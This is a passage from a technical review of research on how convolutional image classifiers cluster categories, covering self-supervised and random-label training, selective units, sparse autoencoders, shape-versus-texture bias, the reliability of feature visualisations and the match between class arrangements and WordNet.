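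The carry-over is far from universal, though. Photographs of the same person hardly clustered. House numbers formed groups, but Lowe and colleagues found that these reflected the colour and font of the digits more than which digit it was. A low score in the table can therefore mean that the network grouped images by visible features they share, but not the ones that the dataset's labels pick out.

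Before clustering, Lowe and colleagues usually compressed the activation vectors with UMAP, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups. This matters less here than in a plot, because UMAP was not given the labels and so could not directly make the groups match them.

### Why new classes might cluster

Galanti and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation for this carry-over. They treated each class as a random draw from a large pool of possible classes, just as statisticians treat each photograph as a random draw from its class. If a network forms tight, widely separated clusters for a large enough sample of training classes, it should do roughly the same for other classes from that pool.

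They proved a bound of this kind for the class-distance normalised variance, V, which is low when two classes are tight compared with the distance between their means. The expected V for two new classes is at most the average V for the training classes plus an extra term. This term is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training classes, so halving it takes about four times as many classes. It also grows quickly as the smallest distance between any two class means in the pool shrinks, so a single pair of classes that the network can't tell apart would make the bound useless.

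A low V also limits the errors of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class mean. With k new classes and n labelled images of each to estimate the means, the expected error is at most:

16 (k − 1) V (1 + 1/n)

For five classes and five images of each, this bound is 77 times V, so it guarantees nothing unless V is below 0.013. Galanti and colleagues derived much tighter bounds for classes with a symmetrical spread. The general bound shows why tight clusters should help with new classes, but it is too loose to predict how well a real network will do on them.

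Their experiments showed the effect more convincingly. They trained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 classes and measured V on classes they had left out. As the number of training classes increased, the new classes became tighter and the training classes became looser. On most datasets the new classes remained much looser than the training classes; handwritten characters were the exception. The new clusters were still good enough for a linear classifier to reach 72% accuracy on ImageNet photographs when given five labelled images of each of five new classes. Guessing would give 20%.

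This result is compatible with the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that tighter clusters go with worse performance on other datasets. They measured the tightness of the training classes, while good performance here depends on the tightness of the new classes. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments, these two measures moved in opposite directions as the number of training classes grew. A network that has to distinguish 60 classes presumably needs more varied features than one that distinguishes five, and it can't compress each class as much.

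Hui and colleagues argue that Galanti and colleagues did not show neural collapse on new images in the strict sense, which requires the spread within each class to vanish after enough training, whatever the size of the training set. They also found that when a network had learned only two broad classes, further collapse made it worse at learning the narrower classes within them.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that old and new classes come from the same pool. Galanti and colleagues' results on two datasets of small photographs suggest how much this matters. Both datasets use the same 100 classes, but CIFAR-FS divides them at random into training classes and new ones, while FC-100 keeps related classes together, so its new classes belong to broad groups missing from training. With five images per class, accuracy was 81% on CIFAR-FS and 57% on FC-100. Rangoli and microscope images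 are even further from anything in ImageNet, so the theory does not predict that they will cluster, and poor clustering there would not be evidence against it.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised training uses no labels. In its most common form, a program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours. Training then pulls the activation vectors of the two versions together and pushes those of different photographs apart. Two photographs of tabbies are pushed apart like any other pair, because nothing marks them as belonging together. If the clusters came only from labels, a network trained this way should not form them.

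Lowe and colleagues tested three self-supervised ResNet-50 networks on new ImageNet photographs, and the resulting groups agreed 44% to 47% with the ImageNet classes. This is about two thirds of the agreement for the network trained with labels, and more than 20 times that for raw pixels. They also tested Vision Transformers. Excluding one method that works poorly without further training, self-supervised networks scored 9.8 percentage points below label-trained ones on datasets with the same kinds of images and classes as ImageNet, and 4.1 points above them on very different images, such as satellite photographs and microscope slides.

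After further training on ImageNet's labels, the same self-supervised networks improved by 11.1 points on datasets like ImageNet and lost 5.8 points on the very different ones. One ResNet-50 rose from 44% to 69% on ImageNet itself but fell from 74% to 62% on satellite photographs and from 43% to 22% on tumour tissue. This is the clearest measurement of what labels contribute, because it compares the same networks before and after that training. Training on labels makes the clusters of the labelled classes more distinct and some others less distinct, much as the results of Kornblith and colleagues suggest.

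Human categories still influence self-supervised training to some extent. People collected ImageNet's photographs class by class, so most show one clear example of a class. Lowe and colleagues also used ImageNet's labels to choose the settings of their clustering algorithms. People also chose how to alter the images during training, so the networks learned to disregard changes in colour or framing.

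A network trained without such alterations produces quite different clusters. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, examined the convolutional network described in the first section, which learned only to remove noise from small ImageNet photographs. They averaged each of the 512 features in its middle block over the whole image and grouped the images' feature vectors with k-means. The clusters grouped dogs by pose rather than breed. Cars of different makes shared a cluster if they faced the same way, while similar cars facing different ways did not. Other clusters held round objects of many kinds, sea creatures against blue water, or athletes and dogs on grass.

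Even when k-means started from the means of the ImageNet classes, it moved away from them and arrived at similar groups. Pose was one of the main things that organised the images in this network, whereas it made almost no difference for the sleeping and standing cats in networks trained with labels. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that pose is prominent in the images and that label training suppresses it.

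Kadkhodaie and colleagues also report that the centres of the clusters were more than two standard deviations apart, measured along the line between them, and that the labelled classes overlapped more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because k-means divides any cloud of points into compact groups, whether or not there are gaps in it. For example, cutting a single bell curve in half gives two groups whose means are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. The similarity of the images within each cluster is better evidence that the groups are real.

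### Training with random labels

Random labels give the most extreme test. Anagnostidis and colleagues gave each training image a fixed random label and trained networks until they had learned every label. To check whether images of the same true class still lay close together, they then classified each new image by the true labels of its 20 nearest training images. The table gives the accuracy for a ResNet-18. "Altered" means that the network saw a newly altered version of each image every time, with random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images.

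| Dataset | Guessing | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, altered | True labels | True labels, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Learning random labels without alterations destroyed most of the category structure that the untrained network had. With alterations, the network came close to one trained on the true labels, even though its labels contained no information about the classes.

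Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the network's limited capacity. The network can memorise a label for each of 50,000 fixed images, but not for every possible cropped or recoloured version of them. To learn the labels, it has to find features that stay the same across these versions, and other images of the same class tend to share those features. Neither the training objective nor the grouping improved for about 3,000 passes through the data, and then both improved quickly.

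The altered images give the network some guidance, since every version of a photograph keeps its label. For this reason, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) left alterations out of their experiments in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* But the network learns from the alterations only which changes to ignore within one photograph. They don't connect one cat with another, so different cats must have ended up close together because of what their photographs have in common.

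The results depended heavily on the layer. The figures in the table come from the end of the main convolutional part of the network, where images were still arranged largely by what they showed. Anagnostidis and colleagues followed this with a small additional part containing one hidden layer. In that layer, an image's neighbours predicted the random labels well but the true classes no better than chance. Someone who examined only that layer would have found groups of unrelated images and wrongly concluded that training had created all the order in the network.

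Early layers depend even less on the labels. Maennel and colleagues proved, for simplified data, that when a network trains on random labels, the variation among its first filters has on average the same principal axes (uncorrelated directions of variation) as the data. The filters may still vary most along a different axis than the data do. The same alignment nearly held between the first filters and small image patches in networks trained on real photographs, whether the labels were true or random. A patch of three by three pixels has almost nothing to do with whether the photograph shows a cat, so the labels hardly affect what the first filters learn from it. In some settings, a network that had first learned random labels then learned the true labels of new photographs faster. In others it learned them more slowly, because its later layers had become too specialised.

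Labels that fit the images poorly also take more layers to learn. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), networks trained with more wrong labels needed more layers before they could sort their training images by the nearest class mean. The depth at which a class becomes separable may therefore be a better sign of shared visual features than how tightly it clusters in the last layer, since training can produce tight clusters from almost any set of images. Testing this requires training the same network on the same images with better and worse labels, so the late appearance of class clusters in ResNet-152 does not show on its own that ImageNet's labels fit its photographs badly.

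## Which visual features do the members of a category share?

To find out what the members of a cluster have in common, researchers have to examine the units, and combinations of units, that respond to the images. Every image of a class might activate the same units, or each might activate only some of the units associated with the class, as in a family resemblance. In either case, the units could be responding to a shape, a texture or the water behind a boat.

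### Units that prefer one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index of how strongly a unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. In a convolutional layer, each filter counts as one unit, and its responses are averaged over all positions in the image. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. At 0.5, the unit is three times as active for its preferred class as for the others.

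The selectivity index measures how distinctive a feature is, not how many members of the class have it, so high selectivity does not mean that all members share the feature. A unit that responds to one in ten photographs of cats and to nothing else has a selectivity of 1. A unit that responds fully to every photograph of a cat and half as strongly to everything else has a selectivity of only 0.33, even though it detects something all the cats share.

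To find out whether selective units matter, Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time by setting their output to zero. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, it did less damage (the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43). Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. They warned that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

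They had measured damage over all classes together, however, which can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured each class separately in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls, and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs.

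For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. The classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the units responded to. Chance can't explain that match, though it would make the largest of 365 changes above average. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units made almost no difference.

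These units seem to detect visible things that several classes share, such as beds, rather than the classes themselves. The network depends on the bed unit to recognise both bedrooms and youth hostels, but it still recognised many bedrooms without that unit.

The two studies mostly agree on the facts but differ on how well a unit's selectivity predicts the damage to individual classes. Zhou and colleagues call it a good predictor, while *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a fairly weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

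Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing a unit from a trained network does little harm if other units carry the same information, even when that information is essential. So instead of removing units, they added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity.

In a ResNet-18 trained on small ImageNet photographs, penalising class selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. The network was as accurate as one trained normally even at an average selectivity of 0.12, where a unit is only about 1.3 times as active for its preferred class as for the rest. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, in the worst case to about 25%.

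The network might have spread its selectivity over combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective over the network as a whole, but in the last two convolutional layers they stayed about equally selective however strong the penalty was. The output layer computes each class's score from a weighted sum of units, so some class-selective combinations probably have to exist just before it. These two layers are also where images cluster by class, so the clusters don't depend on single units that are each selective for one class.

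Selective units may matter more early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they appear in the first passes through the training images, and that removing them then harms the network more than removing them later.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) tested whether images of one class depend on the same filters. The researchers ranked a layer's filters by how far their reconstructed signal was concentrated on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. They then removed filters in that order, in reverse order or at random while the network classified other photographs of Birmans. With 70% of the filters gone, the class probability was 0.61 if the tail filters went first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if the tail filters went last. The ranking based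 on one cat therefore carried over to other cats of the same breed, which suggests that their photographs rely on many of the same filters. But the probability was still 0.61 after most of the tail filters had gone, so no small set of them was indispensable.

### Subgroups within a class

Images of a class may fall into recognisable types even if they share many units. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) looked for such types in a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They took the penultimate activation vectors of images of one class and approximated each as a weighted sum of the same few patterns, which they called styles. Depending on the class, the styles differed in the object's pose, size, colour or condition, or in what else was in the picture.

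In one test, Wei and colleagues used 180 photographs of tomatoes, 30 for each of six labels: ripe, unripe, fresh, mouldy, diced and sliced. The method found six styles without using these labels. One was strongest for diced tomatoes, weaker for sliced ones and weakest for whole ones. Another ran from fresh and ripe tomatoes, through diced and sliced ones, to mouldy and unripe ones. When they searched for the photographs most like a sliced tomato, they found tomatoes of similar shape using the first style and tomatoes that were similarly edible using the second.

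The styles overlap, since one photograph can have a large amount of several, and they don't match the six labels one to one. The number of styles means little, because the researcher chooses it and Wei and colleagues judged the results mostly by eye.

Classes also differed in how much their features depended on position in the image. For terriers, the network had learned much the same feature, a dog's head, at every position. For monasteries, it had learned domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. A close-up of a monastery door and a distant view of its dome could therefore both count as monasteries while sharing very few features.

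The output layer limits how a class's subgroups can be arranged. If two activation vectors both get a higher score for cat than for any other class, so does every weighted average of them. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, so if the cat score is higher than the dog score at both points, it is also higher everywhere on the line between them. In the earlier example of dial telephones and smartphones, two classes each had groups at opposite corners of a square. That arrangement can't occur in the penultimate layer of a network that classifies all four groups correctly, because the point in the middle would have to belong to both classes. Subgroups can still be far apart, as long as no other class lies between them.

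### Features made of several units

A layer's features may correspond to combinations of units rather than to single units. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have units by using a different combination for each feature. This idea, called superposition, would explain why some units respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover such features. It learns a long list of directions in a layer's activation space, usually several times as many as the layer has units. It then has to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of only a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength:

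x ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_Kv_K, with most of the u equal to 0

Here x is the activation vector, the v are the learned directions (the features) and the u are their strengths for this image. Training uses no class labels. Afterwards, researchers look at the images where a feature is strongest and try to name what those images share. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes an early success. Researchers had already found a family of units that detect curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, but the family had gaps. A sparse autoencoder filled some of these gaps with curve detectors that researchers could not find by examining single units.

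In later layers, the features are often parts of objects, and different classes share many of them. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built sparse autoencoders into image classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, so that each class score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions. A wheel feature in a late layer served several classes. A feature for the colour yellow in an early layer supplied only 4.3% of the score for school bus. One feature for a fox's head served only two classes, while many classes shared features for fur and eyes. Sharing was more common in earlier layers.

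Some features, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face, matched nothing on a list of object parts that people had drawn up in advance. A person can recognise these features once they see them, but a study that started from such a list would have missed them.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to recognise types of aircraft, then analysed it with sparse autoencoders. Several features matched visible parts of aircraft, but others still mixed unrelated things, and it was often hard to tell exactly which part of the image a feature corresponded to.

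Most of the other results come from transformers, so they are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, has separate features for the ears, body, face and paws of rabbits, and another for the shadows of dogs. *ConceptScope* (2025) lists features for puppies, groups of dogs and dog leashes, none of which is present in every photograph of a dog. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one feature that responded to gull-like birds and another that responded to heads and throats across more varied classes.

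*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) counts how many features match whole categories. For each feature, the researchers listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the narrowest category in the WordNet hierarchy that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to eight of the ten classes in its category has a coverage of 0.8. The measure is strict because a single unrelated class can sharply lower the coverage. If a whale feature also responds to an airliner, the narrowest category that contains both is very broad, and the coverage falls almost to zero.

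The table shows how many directions in DINOv2 had high coverage, over all 40 layers.

| Directions examined | Total | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

In layer 36, 90 of the 12,288 features responded to every class in a broader category and to no other classes. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. This is far more than expected by chance, but less than 1% of the layer's features. In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones.

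The number of class-specific features also depends on the type of sparse autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares four types on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. One type produced features that matched certain classes perfectly, including tench, French horn and gas pump. Each of these features was active for every image in its class and for no others. The other three types produced features that were more often active together and matched single classes less well. Since all four types analysed the same network, a perfect match may partly reflect the autoencoder's built-in assumptions. Ten very different classes are also much easier to tell apart than 1,000.

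Some newer methods use class labels. *SALVE* (2025) ranks the features of a ResNet-18 by their average strength over a class. A high average can come from moderate activity in every image or strong activity in a few, so the ranking alone does not show that a feature is common to the class. *ClasSAE* (2026) trains the autoencoder to assign its features to classes. This allows for family resemblance, since a class might be assigned 40 features while each image uses only eight. If each image used a random eight of the 40, two images would share 1.6 features on average, and about 14% of pairs would share none. But because the training encourages features to belong to classes, the result can't show how class-specific the network's features would otherwise be.

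### Shape or texture

A list of features such as wheels, fur and eyes does not explain how a network recognises them. The network might respond to their shape, surface pattern or colour.

The best-known experiment on this is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), by Robert Geirhos and five colleagues. They used style transfer to make pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair. People mostly classified these pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. This texture bias became the standard account of how such networks recognize objects.

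The design can show which cue wins when two conflict, but not whether a network needs that cue in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. Suppose the right texture adds 3 points to a class's score, the right shape adds 2, and the network needs a lead of 1.5 points to recognise an object. In a picture that combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, texture always wins. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph, the shape still gives a lead of 2 points, so the network recognises the object.

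Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also found practical problems with the pictures. The textures still contained colours and pieces of outline, and they filled a much larger area than the shape because they covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the objects, which may have led them to choose by shape.

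Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They disrupted local shape, such as the shape of parts, in the same way with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each.

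The table shows accuracy on each kind of altered image as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a transformer trained on images with captions, and the others are convolutional networks.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
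| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape caused by far the largest losses, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training.

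However, the comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A stronger filter would have removed more texture but also more shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could cause errors unrelated to the object. And the modern training methods include alterations similar to shuffling, which may be why networks trained with them do better on shuffled images.

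The table also supports part of the older claim. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depends more than people do on texture, as it does on every other cue.

Both experiments suggest that these networks rely less on the overall arrangement of an object than on its details. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the image was cut into nine pieces and rearranged, which destroys the outline of any large object. Whether the remaining details count as texture or local shape depends partly on how those terms are defined. An eye or a patch of spoked wheel fits inside a 37-pixel square, and the chair texture in the 2019 pictures also contained contours. Rosch and colleagues found that members of everyday categories such as chair have similar outlines, but a network can evidently recognise most of them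 without using the outline.

Tests on sketches also hint at what a convolutional network's clusters depend on. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activation vectors of ImageNet photographs and tested them on pencil sketches of the same classes, which keep the outline but have little texture or colour. Accuracy fell from 80% on photographs to 29% on sketches with a ResNet, and from 83% to 62% with DINOv2. The ResNet's cat cluster apparently leaves out many drawings of cats that people would easily recognise. The two networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helps with sketches.

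All these experiments measure the network's final decisions. In *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, Guest and Love (2019) instead measured similarity in the activation spaces of Inception-v3. They compared a test picture with one of the same shape and another of the same colour. The picture with the same colour tended to be closer to the test picture in the early layers, while the one with the same shape tended to be closer in the late layers. Although shape became relatively more important in the late layers, two simple properties, orientation and the fineness of a pattern, were also easier to read from these layers than from the early ones.

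Which features matter also depends on the classes. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on satellite and aerial photographs, smoothing the texture reduced performance much more than it did for ordinary photographs. Classes such as fields and residential areas have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline. Networks trained on medical images tended to rely more on colour, which is often a sign of disease in photographs of skin or tissue.

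### Categories defined by texture

If convolutional networks represented texture much as people do, images that people describe with the same texture word should cluster. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,640 images in 47 classes, such as striped, bumpy, woven and blotchy. The study used 12 convolutional networks pretrained to recognise objects.

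They described the texture of an image by how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds in the same places:

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, m) F(j, m)

Here F(i, m) is the response of filter i at position m, and the sum runs over all positions. If one filter detects vertical lines and another detects red, G is large when the image has red vertical lines. Moving the lines around doesn't change G, because the sum doesn't depend on where they are. Style transfer, the technique behind the 2019 pictures, uses the same description.

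They then used an algorithm to divide the images into 47 clusters based on these descriptions, and calculated how much information an image's cluster gives about its class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best result for any layer of any network was about 2.7 bits, which is equivalent to narrowing the 47 classes down to about seven equally likely ones. Clusters from later layers matched people's classes better, and for most networks the last layer tested was best.

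Images in some of these categories do share texture, but much less consistently than people's labels would suggest. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because people could choose more than one word for an image, such as "woven" and "striped" for the same cloth. Dividing the images into 47 separate groups may therefore never match the classes perfectly. Networks that better predicted brain activity and human object recognition did not match the texture classes any better (the correlation with the overall score was −0.13).

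### Backgrounds and companions

Some of the visual features that images of a class share aren't part of the object. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) gives many examples from InceptionV1. An activation atlas is a map of the patterns of activity in one layer. To make it, researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce a similar pattern in the network.

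They also estimated which classes each cell supports. For each class, they multiplied each unit's activation by how fast the class's score would rise with a small increase in that activation, then added up the products.

In a middle layer, one region of the atlas showed animal heads, with eyes, fur and noses that did not belong to any particular species. Nearby regions showed legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and water. The water cells contained no visible animals, but they supported the classes starfish, stingray and hippopotamus as well as lakeside. Another region showed people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so these cells supported classes for things that people use, wear or do, such as hammer, flute, bow tie and basketball.

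The score for the class fireboat, for example, came mainly from cells that showed windows, cranes and water. The window cells supported streetcar even more strongly than fireboat, so the surroundings, water or buildings, largely distinguished the two classes. In this layer, a fireboat shares one feature with streetcars and another with starfish, and only the combination is typical of fireboats. By the last layer, some features had merged. Sand and water were separate in the middle layer but formed a single feature for sandbar in the last.

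*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports something similar for a feature that a ResNet-50 used to recognise volleyball. Among the units that best predicted this feature, one responded to the edges of a net and to balls high in the air, another to athletes in indoor gyms, and a third to close-ups of nets with hands or arms. The first unit also responded to other grid-like textures, apparently because they resemble nets. For a class such as volleyball, these accompanying objects and settings are arguably part of what the label means. Water is not part of what makes an animal a starfish, but training a network only to predict labels does nothing to make it treat the two cases differently.

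The support scores in an atlas approximate what the network could use in a typical picture. They don't show what would happen if the background changed. Averaging can also produce a pattern that no actual image has. Still, the atlas led to at least one prediction that the researchers could check by changing an image: adding a picture of a baseball could switch the network's answer from grey whale to great white shark. Removing the bed unit gave more direct evidence that accompanying objects matter, because it made the network much worse at recognising youth hostels, which are buildings rather than beds. Neither result measures how much of a cluster's tightness comes from the background, which would require photographs of the same objects in different surroundings.

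### Are pictures of features reliable?

The pictures in an activation atlas are feature visualisations. To make one for a single unit, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The result often looks like a collage of eyes, feathers or wheels, and researchers have relied heavily on such pictures to name what units detect.

Very different pictures can have nearly the same effect on a network. Wei and colleagues generated six images with completely different colours whose activation vectors in the last convolutional layer were all less than 1% away from that of the same photograph. Because the method could produce many different pictures, researchers add rules that favour natural-looking ones. Some of what a viewer sees therefore comes from those rules and not from the network.

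In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that visualisations can also be completely wrong. They altered a ResNet-50 so that all 512 units in one layer had almost the same visualisation, without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. The alteration did not affect ordinary photographs because it was triggered only by the unusually high activations that visualisations produce.

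Nobody tampers with most networks in this way, so they also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a visualisation for the cat output shows what makes photographs of cats similar, it should activate much the same units as those photographs do. For each layer, they compared the activations of visualisations and photographs of the same class, using a scale that can be written as:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) ÷ (s_same − s_diff)

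Here s_vis is the average similarity between a class's visualisation and its photographs, s_same is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. For the class "cat", a score of 1 means the visualisation is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to one another. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes, such as pizzas or airplanes, are.

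The score was near 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low score is not very surprising in the earliest layers, where photographs of the same class are hardly more similar to each other than to other photographs. It is a more serious problem in the middle layers, where researchers have used visualisations to identify parts of objects. A visualisation can strongly activate the cat output even if the network processes it differently from photographs of real cats. The rise in the last layers doesn't rule this out, since the program generated the image to produce the right output.

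Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the pictures with the highest and lowest activations is not enough to predict whether the activation for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A visualisation shows only what activates a unit most (or least, if the program minimises the activation). Suppose a unit responds most strongly to a certain picture of a cat's ear, with an activation of 1. It might respond to bottle caps at 0.9 or at 0.1, and the visualisation would be the same in both cases.

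They recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images too. But the photographs that activate a feature most strongly are also extreme cases, so they have a similar weakness. Nine photographs of pointed ears may correctly show what a feature detects, but not how many photographs of cats activate it. To find that out, researchers would also need to look at the photographs of cats that activate it weakly or not at all.

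## Do related categories lie close together because of meaning or because of appearance?

Many features serve several classes, and classes that share features lie close together in activation space. These classes are usually related in meaning. Photographs of cats lie nearer to photographs of dogs than to photographs of cars, and Doimo and colleagues used the density peaks in ResNet-152's activations to build a tree resembling biological taxonomy. Some researchers conclude that networks learn how categories are related in meaning. The rival view is that this arrangement reflects only appearance, since cats also look more like dogs than like cars.

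### The match with WordNet

In *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021) compared the arrangement of classes in AlexNet with WordNet, the source of ImageNet's hierarchy. They ran 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, 50 per class, through the pretrained network, averaged the last layer's outputs over each class, and correlated the averages for every pair of classes. The correlations ranged from 0.99 for toy poodles and miniature poodles to −0.62 for snails and fur coats, with a mean of 0.21.

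For similarity in meaning, they used a formula based only on positions in the hierarchy:

similarity(X, Y) = 2N ÷ (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of steps from the top of the hierarchy down to X and Y, and N is the number of steps down to the narrowest category that contains both. If two breeds of dog are each ten steps down and their narrowest shared category is nine steps down, their similarity is 0.9. If a dog and a car are each ten steps down but their narrowest shared category is only two steps down, their similarity is 0.2. Unlike the distance that Deselaers and Ferrari used, this measure doesn't depend on how many photographs ImageNet has of each category.

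Across all pairs of classes, similarity in AlexNet correlated with similarity in WordNet at 0.56. The division between animals and artefacts can't be the only cause, because the correlation was 0.70 among living things alone and 0.41 among artefacts alone. The correlation was lower in the first two convolutional layers (0.21 and 0.15) than in the next three (0.41, 0.51 and 0.53). Two VGG networks and three ResNets arranged the classes almost as AlexNet did, with correlations above 0.89.

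ImageNet's labels don't indicate which classes are related, but the networks still learned relations similar to those people wrote into WordNet. Huang and colleagues infer that such relations can emerge from learning to recognise objects, and that people may not need to be taught them explicitly either.

The relations between categories appeared early in training. When Huang and colleagues retrained AlexNet from scratch, the correlation with WordNet was already 0.60 after one pass through the photographs, when the network classified only 8.9% of new photographs correctly, compared with 51% at the end. The relations between 19 broad groups, such as birds and devices, levelled off within that first pass, at a correlation of 0.65. Relations within the groups took about 40 passes to level off, at an average of 0.38. The network could therefore separate birds from furniture while it still misclassified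 most new photographs. This could mean that it learns broad semantic relations first, or that birds and furniture look very different.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the order came from things that appear together in photographs. They trained another AlexNet on images that were white except inside a box around one object. Its class similarities correlated at 0.83 with those of the ordinary network. Scenery and neighbouring objects are therefore not the main source of the order, although the boxes still contained some background.

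### Two results from 2026

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar order in a much smaller network with three convolutional layers. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has four vehicle classes and six animal classes. For each class, they listed how strongly each of the 128 filters in the last convolutional layer favoured it, then calculated the cosine similarity between these lists. The mean similarity was 0.86 between two vehicles, 0.85 between two animals and 0.72 between a vehicle and an animal. Cats and dogs were the most similar pair (0.97), and airplanes and frogs the least similar (0.59).

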